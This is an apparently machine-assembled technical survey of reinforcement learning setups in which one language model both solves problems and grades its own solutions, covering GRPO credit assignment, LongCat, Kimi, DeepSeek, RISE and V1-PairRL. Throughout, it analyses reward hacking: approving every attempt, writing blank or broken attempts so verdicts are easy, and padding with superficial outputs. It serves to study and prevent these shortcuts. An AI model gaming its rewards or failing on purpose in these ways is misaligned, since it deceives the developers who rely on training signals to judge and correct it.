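# Shortcuts in training loops where a model grades its own work, and the attempt to prevent them by tying verification rewards to the quality of what is verified

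## How one model comes to both solve and grade

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers widely use this method to teach large language models to solve problems in mathematics, programming and other fields. In some training runs, the model both solves problems and judges whether its own solutions are good.

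When one model both solves problems and grades the solutions, it can find shortcuts that raise its score without improving its solutions. It may learn to approve whatever it writes. Or, if it is rewarded for judging accurately, it may learn to write solutions so bad that they are easy to judge. Some designers have tried to prevent this by tying the reward for judging to the quality of the solution. Whether such a tie is needed, and what form it should take, depends on how a reward changes a language model and which parts of the model's output the change affects.

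### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) describe this process in reinforcement learning terms in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*. The model is the *policy*, a rule that takes the prompt and the text so far and gives a probability for each possible next token. One complete output is a trajectory, or *rollout*, which includes any steps where the model runs code or searches the web.

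The *reward* is a number assigned to the finished rollout. The primer *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the simplest training rule, which raises or lowers the log-probability of the whole output in proportion to the reward minus a baseline. The baseline represents the policy's expected reward, and the difference is called the *advantage*. Because an output's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, the update applies the same advantage to every token.

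Most of the designs discussed here get their baseline from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, estimates the baseline by training a second network, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO instead samples several outputs for the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline.

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at a problem and they earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the right attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. An attempt's advantage therefore depends on how its reward compares with those of the other attempts at the same problem. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here about 0.43, which gives roughly +1.73 and −0.58. (The examples below leave out this scaling because it doesn't change the sign of any advantage.) *GRPO, Dr.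 GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, the update is largest if the group splits evenly, and there is no update if all the rewards are 0 or all are 1.

Basic GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage, however much it contributed to the result. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 3,000-token derivation in which "Let" and "=" get as much credit as the step that decides the argument. The effect is more severe in long tasks with many tool calls. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, describes how one wrong early call leads to the same penalty for dozens of correct actions that follow it. When a model only solves problems, this mostly makes training less efficient, but once the output also contains a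 judgement, it affects the model's incentives.

### Ground truth and reward hacking

In mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from an automatic check, which compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. Such a check supplies *ground truth*, a measure of correctness that does not depend on the model in training. The term overstates the check's reliability a little, because a program can pass every test in a suite and still fail on inputs that the suite leaves out.

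When the measured reward differs from the real goal, training optimises the reward. This is usually called *reward hacking*. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy reward as hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the latter. The paper also proves that if every possible randomised policy is allowed, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does and trivial ones that give every policy the same score.

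In everyday use, "reward hacking" also covers cases where the reward rises but quality doesn't change, and a self-judging model can take shortcuts of both kinds. Hacking is common even with automatic checks. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) tracked a model as it trained on instruction-following tasks with programmed checks, and used a separate language model to classify its responses. The share of responses that passed the checks by superficial means, such as very brief text or placeholder filler, rose from 4.5% before training to 40.1% at the end.

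A trainer who watches only the reward will not see this happening. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a strong version of this point for a fixed checker that never rejects correct work. The prompts, responses and rewards from a training run look statistically the same whether or not some of the accepted responses are wrong, so a monitor needs outside information, such as audits of some accepted responses, to tell the two cases apart. The proof does not cover a checker that changes during training, though letting the checker change seems unlikely to make the errors easier to detect.

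### Why developers want the model to check itself

Many tasks have no automatic check. Srivastava and Aggarwal note that much alignment work rarely has one correct response, only a range of responses that people like more or less. Even when training problems come with an answer key, users' later questions do not, so a model that could tell its good answers from its bad ones would be more useful to them.

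Training a model to solve problems does not reliably teach it to grade solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, rewarding them only for correct solutions, and then had them judge a set of another model's solutions. Judging accuracy barely changed for the smallest model (45.6% to 46.0%), fell for the middle one (59.8% to 55.2%), and rose for the largest, which has 7 billion parameters (64.5% to 68.8%).

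Judging one's own work seems harder still. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. Among the models with post-training, better solvers accepted their own wrong solutions more often. The gain from keeping only the answers a verifier accepts was smallest when solver and verifier were the same model and largest when they came from different families. Part of this may be because some of the stronger models already check their work while solving (the Qwen3 models did so in 96% of outputs), which leaves less for a further check to find. However, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that of 20 models, 8 favoured their own outputs, 9 marked them down, and 3 showed no clear bias. A developer therefore cannot assume that a good solver judges its own work well, so it is natural to make judging part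 of the training.

### Two uses for a verdict

The *attempt* is the part of the output that tries to solve the problem, and the *verdict* is the model's judgement of the attempt. A verdict may be a yes or no, a score, or a stated degree of confidence. It can enter training in two different ways.

With a *self-graded reward*, the verdict sets the reward for the attempt. This needs no ground truth, which makes it attractive for tasks that have none. With a *verification reward*, the verdict is itself a piece of work that someone else marks: the model earns reward when its verdict agrees with ground truth, or with a judge that the designers trust. Each can give full reward where nobody has solved anything:

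- Self-graded reward: wrong attempt, verdict "correct", reward 1.
- Verification reward: blank attempt, verdict "incorrect", reward 1.

A self-graded reward depends only on the model's own verdict. If one attempt in a group of four gets a "correct" and the other three do not, it has an advantage of +0.75 whether or not its answer is right. Training then favours attempts that get a "correct", and if the update also covers the tokens of the verdict, it makes the model more likely to answer "correct" whatever the attempt. Once all four attempts get a "correct" every time, their advantages are all zero and learning stops with the reward at its maximum. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls this state always-yes collapse.

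A verification reward does not encourage a model to approve everything, provided that the model sees enough wrong attempts. Chen and colleagues, who also trained models on judging alone, put equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in every batch, so a model that always said "correct" would have earned half the possible reward. But some attempts are much easier to judge than others, and a blank page is the easiest of all. If the reward for the verdict can influence how the model writes attempts, the model can make its verdicts more accurate by writing worse attempts. This can be called *deliberate failure*, though the term implies no intention, only that training has made poor attempts more likely because they earn more reward. *V1* (2026), which presents a method for training one model in both roles, describes a generator that degrades "to maximize the verifier's ease of judgment".

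### Where the credit goes

Everything turns on that "if". Consider a rollout in which the model writes an attempt and then a verdict on it. The designer can send the reward for the verdict back in either of these ways:

- *Joint credit*: attempt + verdict → one combined reward → one advantage → all tokens of the attempt and the verdict.
- *Separate credit*: attempt → reward for solving → tokens of the attempt only; verdict → verification reward → tokens of the verdict only.

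In this variation on the earlier group of four, one of the wrong attempts is a blank page. The model misjudges its right attempt and one of its wrong ones, but judges the other two accurately. Under joint credit, the combined reward is the plain sum of the two rewards.

| Attempt | Verdict | Reward for solving | Verification reward | Attempt's advantage, separate credit | Attempt's advantage, joint credit |
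|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | "incorrect" | 1 | 0 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | "correct" | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Wrong | "incorrect" | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Blank page | "incorrect" | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Training with separate credit makes the blank page less likely, whereas training with joint credit increases its likelihood by as much as that of the only right solution in the group.

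Suppose the policy solves a certain kind of problem with probability *p* when it tries, and judges its serious attempts correctly with probability *a*. A serious rollout then earns *p* + *a* on average, while a blank page earns 0 for solving and 1 for the verdict. The blank page therefore earns more on average whenever *p* is less than 1 − *a*, which happens on problems that the model rarely solves and judges badly.

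A blank page should never earn more than a serious attempt if the model judges sensibly, since rejecting every serious attempt would already make its verdicts accurate with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of problems it solves. But a model that is too lenient with its own work can be less accurate than that. Suppose it solves 20% of the problems, accepts 90% of its correct attempts, and rejects only 60% of its wrong ones. Its verdicts are then accurate 66% of the time, so a serious attempt earns an average of 0.86 (0.20 for solving and 0.66 for judging), while a blank page earns 1. Giving judging more weight than solving makes the blank page the better choice in more cases. If the verification reward counts double, the blank page earns more even when 85% of the model's verdicts are accurate.

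This arithmetic describes what the reward favours. A training run might not get there, because the policy must occasionally produce something like a blank page before an update can reinforce it.

There are simple ways to credit the attempt and the verdict separately. Chen and colleagues make judging its own task, in which the prompt contains the problem and the finished attempt, and the model writes only the verdict. Updates train the model only on what it writes in response to a prompt, so the verdict's reward isn't applied to the attempt. A designer can also keep both parts in one rollout and compute an advantage for each. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) divides credit more finely in training that combines several rewards. Its method replays a response with and without the information that a given check relies on, finds the tokens whose predicted probabilities shift, and places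 that reward's advantage mainly on those tokens.

Separate credit stops the verification reward from directly affecting the attempt. It can still do so indirectly, because the two roles have *shared weights*: the same parameters produce attempts and verdicts, so an update to one role changes the other. This effect can be large. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on judging solved 38.4% of problems across six benchmarks, compared with 38.9% for a copy trained on solving, and its answers were about a quarter as long. The effect was helpful here but may not always be. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other in ways that entrench their shared blind spots.

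### Tying the verification reward to quality

*Quality coupling* is any rule that makes the verification reward, or its influence on training, depend on how good the judged attempt is. The term is adapted from the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a training recipe where the influence of verification is "coupled with the quality of the corresponding generated trajectories". The definition covers both formulas that multiply one reward by another and filters that decide which attempts the model judges. Chen and colleagues, for instance, drop every problem on which all of the model's attempts failed. They do this because the judge learns little from such problems, but the filter also prevents a policy that only produces blank answers from earning any verification reward.

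The strictest coupling would reward a verdict only when the attempt is right. A model would then gain nothing by deliberately failing, for example by submitting a blank page, but it would also have no reason to reject a bad attempt. "Correct" is the accurate verdict whenever a reward is available, so the model could use a different shortcut, approving every attempt, and still get the full verification reward.

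Milder rules can avoid this. Suppose that an accurate verdict on a wrong attempt earns 0.5 instead of 1. The overconfident model described above now gets about 0.62 for a serious rollout and 0.5 for a blank page, so it earns more by trying, and it still earns something for admitting that an attempt has failed. But this advantage depends on how often the model solves the problems. If it solved only 5% of them, a serious rollout would earn 0.38, less than the blank page.

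## LongCat-Flash-Thinking: verification tied to the quality of the attempt

In January 2026 the Chinese technology company Meituan released LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, a model with 560 billion parameters, about 27 billion of which are active for each token. Meituan built it mainly for *agentic* tasks, where a model works through many steps, calling tools or searching the web and reacting to the results. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* has two short paragraphs on training the model to verify its own work. The idea of quality coupling comes from these paragraphs, which leave most of the design unspecified.

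### A stage for when progress stalls

Most of the training rewards the model for completing tasks. When the generator "exhibits signs of stagnation or convergence to local optima", the team switches on a stage in which the model judges its own current rollouts. This stage emphasises challenging cases and ties the influence of verification to the quality of the trajectories being judged. The team wants the extra signal to encourage "faithful improvement of generation rather than degenerate shortcut behaviors".

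Meituan says it added the stage because even models that produce good trajectories often can't tell whether those trajectories are correct. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), which tested models as judges of their own trajectories after reinforcement learning, partly supports this. As the models got better at solving problems, they also got better at judging from the final answer alone, but they could get worse at judging from the full reasoning. The model trained on multi-step agentic tasks did well at judging full reasoning, so the problem may be milder for a model like LongCat.

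The Meituan team also says that verification is easier than generation and typically yields higher rewards. This seems to conflict with their first point, but a model can get high rewards for yes/no verdicts without much skill, for example by rejecting every attempt at a problem it rarely solves.

The timing of the stage makes sense given how the updates work. Meituan uses Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). Like the related GRPO, it compares each rollout with others for the same task, but it limits the size of updates for whole outputs instead of single tokens. When every attempt at a task fails, solving provides no training signal, but judging may still provide one because the verdicts on those failures can differ in accuracy. Meituan doesn't give this explanation, but it follows from the use of group averages.

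Meituan gives no formula for the coupling and does not say what the shortcut was, or whether the team saw it in training or only anticipated it. The only reported result is that self-verification "accelerates model convergence, leading to improved generation performance", with no figures or comparison run to support it. Elsewhere in the report, Meituan does isolate the effect of a training choice, showing that adding simulated user and tool errors to training raised the score on a noisy version of VitaBench, a tool-use benchmark, from 13.3 to 20.5. Without a similar test of self-verification, the finished model's benchmark scores are not evidence that the self-verification stage helped, let alone the coupling.

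Meituan also does not say that it checked the verdicts against an external standard. Chen and colleagues label each attempt by comparing it with a reference solution, then reward the verdict if it matches the label. Meituan probably could have done the same. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes a separate grader that compared the previous model's answers to science and mathematics questions with reference answers. The newer model's synthetic tool-use tasks come with scoring rubrics that the team checked for consistency.

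It is also unclear whether the reward for a verdict counts toward the attempt. The distinct verification stage suggests that the verdict has its own prompt and therefore its own credit. If so, the coupling might have a less serious purpose than preventing deliberate failure, such as limiting the time spent judging worthless trajectories. But if the attempt and verdict share one rollout, GSPO credits them jointly, and deliberate failure is an obvious danger.

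### Three rules that would fit the description

Meituan's wording is compatible with several rules, and the following are reconstructions. Let *s* be the reward for solving, which is 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and let *v* be 1 if the verdict is accurate and 0 otherwise. Without coupling, a rollout under joint credit earns *s* + *v*. Quality could enter in these ways:

- A multiplicative gate: the rollout earns *s* + *s* × *v*, so a verdict pays only if the attempt is right.
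- A graded weight: the rollout earns *s* + *w* × *v*, where *w* increases with the quality of the attempt.
- A filter: the model judges only attempts, or groups of attempts, that meet some standard, and the others earn *s* alone.

Suppose a serious attempt is right 30% of the time, and the model judges it correctly 60% of the time whether it is right or wrong. If the verification reward isn't tied to the quality of the attempt, the model earns 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 on average. It earns 0 + 1 = 1.0 for an obviously broken attempt, which it always judges correctly, so training favours the broken attempt.

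With the gate, the serious attempt earns 0.3 for solving and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for judging, or 0.48 in total. The broken attempt earns nothing. But if the model makes a serious attempt and always answers "correct", it earns 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The table compares these strategies and adds a graded weight that gives half credit for accurate verdicts on wrong attempts.

| Strategy | No coupling | Half weight on wrong attempts | Gate |
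|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempt, verdict 60% accurate | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Serious attempt, always "correct" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Serious attempt, always "incorrect" | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Broken attempt, "incorrect" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The gate stops deliberate failure, but it rewards blanket approval, which pushes the verifier towards the always-yes collapse that *Soft-SVeRL* describes. This does less harm here than with a self-graded reward, because once every verdict is "correct", the gated reward is 2*s*, which is still positive only for correct attempts. The model can keep learning to solve problems while its verdicts become useless. A team that measured only generation could miss this, since the run would look like ordinary training on solving.

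In this example, half weight on wrong attempts makes the 60% accurate verdicts the best of the four strategies. How well a given weight works depends on the difficulty of the problem. Let *p* be the chance of solving it, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*) the corresponding odds, and *a* the accuracy of the verdicts on right and wrong attempts alike. For those verdicts to earn more than either constant answer, the weight on wrong attempts must be

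- above *o* × (1 − *a*)/*a*, or always saying "correct" pays at least as well;
- below *o* × *a*/(1 − *a*), or always saying "incorrect" pays at least as well.

As long as the weight is at most 1, satisfying the second condition also makes the serious attempt worth more than the broken one. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time and its verdicts are 60% accurate, the weight has to lie between about 0.29 and 0.64. For a problem it solves 10% of the time, with the same accuracy, the range is 0.07 to 0.17. These ranges don't overlap, so no single weight works for both problems. With 90% accurate verdicts, the ranges are much wider and a weight of 0.5 would work for both. A fixed weight is therefore hardest to choose when the model judges badly, which is also when it most needs training in judging.

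Another difficulty is that a right/wrong check can't distinguish a serious but wrong attempt from a blank page. A finer measure of quality would help. For a programming task, *w* could be the share of tests the attempt passes. If serious but wrong attempts pass half the tests on average and broken ones pass none, the serious attempt still earns 0.69 in the example, while the broken one falls from 0.50 to 0. Meituan's tool-use rubrics might support this kind of grading. It's harder in mathematics when only the final answer can be checked.

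A filter's effect depends on what it removes. One that excludes every wrong attempt gives the same rewards as the gate. Chen and colleagues drop a group only when all its attempts fail. That filter would be weaker if combined with joint credit, which they do not use. Suppose a group of eight has one broken attempt and seven serious ones from the example. The filter keeps the group if at least one of the seven is right, which happens 92% of the time, so the broken attempt earns 0.92 on average. A serious attempt in its place would earn 0.87. The filter would penalise a policy that always failed, but a single broken attempt would still earn more than a serious one as long as most of the group's attempts were serious. V1-PairRL also uses a pairing rule to control which attempts the model judges, and DeepSeekMath-V2 gives self-assessment a smaller fixed weight than the proof itself.

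No experiment by Meituan shows that a plain sum of rewards would have failed for LongCat. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) reports a related failure in agents trained to work on software repositories. When the researchers added small rewards for behavior such as correct formatting and tool calls to the reward for finishing the task, total reward kept rising while the reward for finishing fell. The agents accumulated the small rewards through operations that neither changed the repository nor submitted a solution. These agents did not judge their own work, but the result shows that an easily earned reward can displace a hard one when a designer adds the two.

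### The emphasis on hard cases

"Challenging cases" could mean problems that the model seldom solves. Elsewhere in the report, Meituan measures a task's difficulty by the model's pass rate before training. Concentrating on hard problems gives the verifier more wrong attempts to reject, so a verifier that approves every attempt is right less often. At a 10% success rate, it is right only one time in ten.

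But if credit is joint, hard problems also increase the need for some form of coupling. Without coupling, and with verdicts still 60% accurate, a serious attempt at a hard problem earns 0.7, compared with 1.0 for a broken one.

A strict gate also works worst on these problems. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail about 66% of the time. The gate then gives no reward for any verdict, so neither solving nor judging provides a signal. Meituan switches verification on when learning has stalled, so a gate could remove the signal when the team most wants it. A graded weight would avoid this complete loss, though it would need to be smaller on harder problems.

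Alternatively, Meituan may mean attempts that are hard to judge, such as a long derivation with one subtle error. Emphasising these would discourage obviously broken work. Suppose the designers weight each verdict by how often the model misjudges that attempt. The broken attempt gets a weight of zero and earns nothing, while the serious one gets a weight of 0.4 and earns 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54. The model can still earn something for catching errors. Under joint credit, however, this rule creates another shortcut. The verification part of the reward is largest for attempts that the model judges correctly half the time, so training would favour attempts that are confusing to judge.

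### Self-grading in other production models

Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have also described production models that grade their own work. Both companies use the model's grade as a reward for its attempt, mainly on tasks without an automatic check, and also train the model to grade.

Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a "self-critique rubric reward" for tasks such as creative writing. The model generates several responses, then ranks them by comparing pairs against a set of rubrics. A ranking can't approve every response equally, as yes/no verdicts can, but it can still favour the wrong qualities. Moonshot first trained the critic on preference data, then continually updated it during reinforcement learning on new rollouts from tasks with verifiable rewards, expecting this to improve its judgement on subjective tasks too. The verifiable tasks provide an external check on the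 subjective verdicts only if the skill transfers, and the report does not isolate that effect. The Kimi website says that "the model acts as its own critic", while the technical report also refers to a "critic model", so it isn't certain that both roles use identical weights throughout training.

Some of the rubrics target attempts to influence the grade. They prohibit opening compliments to the user and any sentence explaining why the response is good. Moonshot acknowledges that the model may sound more certain than it should, because the rules also penalise disclaimers and hedging. This shortcut is in the rubric itself, so even a critic that applied the rubric perfectly would reward the overconfidence.

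*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is more explicit that one network fills both roles. DeepSeek uses simple rules or test cases where it can. For tasks that are hard to verify, it uses a generative reward model (GRM), a language model that evaluates responses, and "the actor network natively functions as the GRM". DeepSeek applies reinforcement learning to both the grading and the generation. It grounds the verdicts with training data that includes rubrics and a small, varied set of human annotations. DeepSeek says that combining the roles gives "highly robust scoring", but presents no comparison with a separate grader alongside that claim. In describing the method, it also doesn't specify how it rewards an individual verdict or mention a rule that ties this reward to the quality of the response.

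Other laboratories' reports show that using a generative reward model does not necessarily mean a model grades its own work. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot extends such graders to coding and search agents, applies them on top of verified rewards, and uses several alternative rubrics to limit reward hacking. The report does not identify the model in training as the grader, and for synthetic visual puzzles Moonshot uses the older Kimi K2 for feedback. *GLM-5* (2026) combines generative graders with rules and other reward models, also without saying that the policy grades itself. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the grader starts from the laboratory's own fine-tuned model but is then trained separately on preference data. An additional verifier reduces the grader's reward for reaching the right preference through faulty reasoning.

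## RISE and V1-PairRL: solving and checking rewarded separately

Reports on production models rarely give the formulas that determine whether a shortcut exists, but studies of smaller models often do. In the four designs below, the model writes an attempt in response to one prompt and a verdict in response to another, and ground truth decides the reward for both. Because the attempt and the verdict are rewarded separately, the verification reward gives the model no direct reason to fail on purpose. Two of the designs do not tie the verification reward to the quality of the attempt, and a third has only a filter that was added for other reasons. The fourth, V1-PairRL, does tie them, because its designers believe that the solver otherwise learns to write empty programs.

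### RISE

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, introduced RISE, short for Reinforcing Reasoning with Self-Verification. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,523 of the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. A training step works like this:

1. The model writes eight attempts at each of 1,024 problems. A program gives an attempt 1 if its final answer is right, −0.5 if it is wrong, and −1 if the attempt does not put an answer in the required box.
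2. The trainer picks 128 of the attempts and puts each into a new prompt, together with the problem and the scoring rules. The model writes eight critiques of each attempt and ends every critique with a predicted score.
3. The same program marks the predictions. A prediction that matches the attempt's actual score earns 1, a wrong prediction earns −0.5, and a missing one earns −1.
4. All the attempts and critiques go into one batch for a PPO update.

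RISE puts solutions and critiques in one batch but credits them separately. PPO's second network, the critic, predicts the final reward from the text so far. With RISE's settings, a token's advantage is the final reward of its own rollout minus that prediction, so the reward for a critique only affects the tokens of that critique. The same critic serves both tasks, but its input includes the prompt, so it can learn that critiques of blank pages nearly always earn 1. An accurate critique of a blank page then has an advantage close to zero and hardly changes the model.

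The reward for solving also discourages the laziest kind of failure. An attempt without a boxed answer is the easiest to score, but it earns less than an ordinary wrong answer. (A nonsensical answer in a box would escape the extra penalty.)

RISE selects attempts for judging regardless of their quality, and Liu and colleagues report no cases of models failing on purpose. On average across five benchmarks, the RISE models solved 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points more of the problems than copies trained only to solve. The accuracy of their verdicts on their own attempts rose far more, from 26.8% to 74.5% for the smallest model, 35.8% to 74.3% for the middle one, and 46.6% to 69.2% for the largest.

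Some of this improvement comes from a change in the model's default verdict. The solving-only models judged about as accurately as they solved (24.0%, 32.5% and 41.7% of the problems), as one would expect if they approved almost everything. RISE trained them to reject more of their attempts. The smallest RISE model solves 2.9% of the problems from AIME 2024, a competition for strong high school students, so a verifier that marked every attempt as wrong could be right up to 97% of the time, compared with 85.0% for the model's own verdicts. On an easier benchmark, MATH500, the model solves 54.6% of the problems and judges 75.9% of its attempts correctly, which is more than it could by giving every attempt the same verdict. So the model did learn to tell right attempts from wrong ones, but less well than the headline figures suggest.

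The verdicts also have some practical value. When the researchers sampled four answers per problem and weighted a majority vote by the model's own verdicts, accuracy rose by 1.9 points for the largest model but only 0.2 for the middle-sized one.

Two further experiments offer evidence on whether learning to judge harms solving. In one, Liu and colleagues varied the amount of verification data from none to an amount equal to the solving data. As it increased, solving accuracy rose, dipped slightly and then rose again, while the verdicts kept getting more accurate. If the verification reward had encouraged poor attempts, solving accuracy should have fallen as the share of verification data grew.

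In the other version, the model judged stored attempts from an earlier model instead of its own. This gave it no reason to fail deliberately, since it never judged what it wrote as a solver. If deliberate failure had been a problem in ordinary RISE, this version should have solved more problems. It solved about as many, and its verdicts were clearly less accurate.

### A weighted loss and separate phases

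*From Solving to Verifying* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to GRPO. Its method, GRPO-Verif, samples eight attempts at a problem and one verdict on each. It computes advantages separately for the attempts and the verdicts, then adds the two losses, with the verdict loss weighted by 0.2. This weight is the same for good and bad attempts, so it doesn't tie the verification reward to the quality of the attempt.

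A right answer or accurate verdict gets a reward of 1, a wrong one −1, and an output with no valid answer or verdict −1.5. The small extra penalty for invalid outputs can have a large effect because GRPO-Verif divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven attempts are wrong and one has no valid answer, the advantages are about +0.38 for each wrong attempt and −2.65 for the one without a valid answer. Training therefore pushes the model away from outputs without a valid answer, even on problems it never solves.

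In a test with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, adding verification barely changed average solving accuracy (38.5%, compared with 38.4% without it) but raised verification accuracy from 32.9% to 37.1%. Most of the verification gain comes from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 25% to 40%. That benchmark has only 40 problems, so the difference is six verdicts. Wang and colleagues report results for only one weight, so it is unclear whether a heavier one would have affected solving.

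Chen and colleagues, whose judging-only training was described earlier, also tried several ways of combining judging with solving. They treated the two as independent objectives and trained them in separate phases. One schedule has 400 steps of judging followed by 600 steps of solving. Another alternates between the two, and each judging phase uses attempts from the solving phase just before it, much like the verification stage that Meituan describes for LongCat. For comparison, they also ran a version that trains both skills in every step.

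The table gives average solving accuracy in percent, first for training on solving alone and then for training on both skills. The studies used different benchmarks and training data, so the rows cannot be compared with each other.

| Design | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 24.0 → 24.4 | 32.5 → 33.5 | 41.7 → 42.9 |
| GRPO-Verif | not tested | 38.4 → 38.5 | not tested |
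| Chen and colleagues, mixed | 20.2 → 21.1 | 28.5 → 28.5 | 38.9 → 37.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, judging first | 20.2 → 21.6 | 28.5 → 29.1 | 38.9 → 38.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, alternating | 20.2 → 22.7 | 28.5 → 29.4 | 38.9 → 40.3 |

The one notable loss is for the largest model with mixed training, and deliberate failure is probably not the reason. Compared with the model trained only to solve, the mixed model did worse on AIME 2025 (9.8% against 18.1%) and AMC23 (59.2% against 65.3%) but better on MATH500 (73.5% against 70.9%). The model trained only to judge scored nearly the same as the mixed model, with 11.7% on AIME 2025, 59.7% on AMC23 and 74.7% on MATH500. The judge-only model's much shorter solutions might help explain its weakness on AIME 2025. Training on judging may have shortened the mixed model's solutions too, through the shared weights, but the study doesn't report their length.

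The judging-only runs are the toughest test of whether separate credit protects the solver. They didn't reward the model for solving, so no reward would have discouraged a drift towards blank answers. Yet at all three model sizes, the models solved about as many problems as copies trained on solving. Chen and colleagues did not test training without the filtering and balancing of attempts described earlier, so we can't conclude that those steps were unnecessary.

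None of the three studies reports deliberate failure, but it would be hard to detect from average accuracy. A model gains the most from failing on purpose on problems it rarely solves, and giving up on those barely lowers the average. A count of blank or malformed attempts over the course of training would be more sensitive, but the studies do not give one.

### V1-PairRL: judging programs in pairs

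In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to pick the best of several programs it had written. Models that rate programs one at a time often give most of them the top score. In one example, 12 of 16 candidates got 10 out of 10, which made the choice between them close to random. The researchers therefore had the model compare programs in pairs. V1-Infer organises these comparisons as a tournament when the model is in use, and V1-PairRL trains the model to solve problems and compare solutions.

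V1-PairRL's objective is

J(θ) = J_Gen(θ) + λ · J_PairVerif(θ),

where θ stands for the shared weights, J_Gen is the objective for solving, J_PairVerif is the objective for judging, and λ is 1. Judging therefore counts as much as solving in the formula, compared with a weight of 0.2 in GRPO-Verif.

A program earns 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 if it fails any or has the wrong format. The model then sees two programs in a new prompt and rates each from 1 to 10, and the trainer converts each rating to a number *v* between 0 and 1. Let *y* be 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. A rating earns 1 − |*v* − *y*| if *v* is within 0.2 of *y*, and nothing otherwise. The verification reward is the average of what the two ratings earn. For example, if *v* is 0.9 for a correct program and 0.3 for an incorrect one, the ratings earn 0.9 and 0, and the reward is 0.45.

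Singh and colleagues say that two features of this design prevent collapses. The first is the 0.2 threshold. Without it, they report, the verifier rates everything at about 0.5, which they call the Safe Bet Collapse. The second is that the verifier trains only on pairs that contain at least one correct program. If it also trained on pairs of wrong programs, which are easy to judge, the generator might start producing empty or trivially wrong code, which they call the Empty Solution Loop.

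This pairing rule ties the verification reward to quality by acting as a filter. It avoids the main weakness of the multiplicative gate considered for LongCat, which gives no reward for recognising a wrong attempt. In a pair with one right and one wrong program, half of the verification reward depends on rejecting the wrong one. A verifier gets 0.5 if it approves both or rejects both, and 1 only if it approves the right one and rejects the wrong one.

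But the model never practises rejecting both programs. This hardly matters for V1's purpose, because if both candidates are wrong, it makes no difference which one the model picks. It could matter if someone used the model to decide whether any candidate was good enough to submit, because in training at least one always was good enough.

### What the V1 experiments compare

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with 4 billion parameters, for 150 steps on 24,000 programming problems. V1-PairRL used four of the eight rollouts per problem for attempts and four for verdicts, while a baseline trained only on solving used all eight for attempts.

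V1-PairRL did better despite training on half as many attempts per problem. With one attempt per problem at test time, it scored 2.9 points higher than the baseline on LiveCodeBench-v5, 2.7 on LiveCodeBench-v6 and 8.7 on CodeContests, all competitive programming benchmarks. When both models chose among 16 attempts using the same tournament, its lead was 3.6, 1.9 and 8.9 points. Most of the advantage was there before selection, so V1-PairRL seems to have helped mainly by making the model better at solving problems.

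Singh and colleagues also trained V1-PointRL, which rates programs one at a time. When each model selected among 16 attempts, V1-PairRL reached 53.9% on LiveCodeBench-v5 and V1-PointRL reached 47.4%. They credit the difference to the pairwise objective. They also report on their project page that training the verifier on the model's current attempts beat training it on stored attempts from the original model by 4.2 to 6.1 points.

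Neither comparison isolates the effect of the pairing rule. V1-PairRL and V1-PointRL also differ in whether the verifier sees one program or two, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to the pairing rule. The abstract of the conference version of *V1* reports gains of 3.8 to 10 points across code, mathematics and domains without automatic checks. In domains without automatic checks, the pairing rule could work only if some other judge decided which attempts counted as right.

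### Does a middling rating pay?

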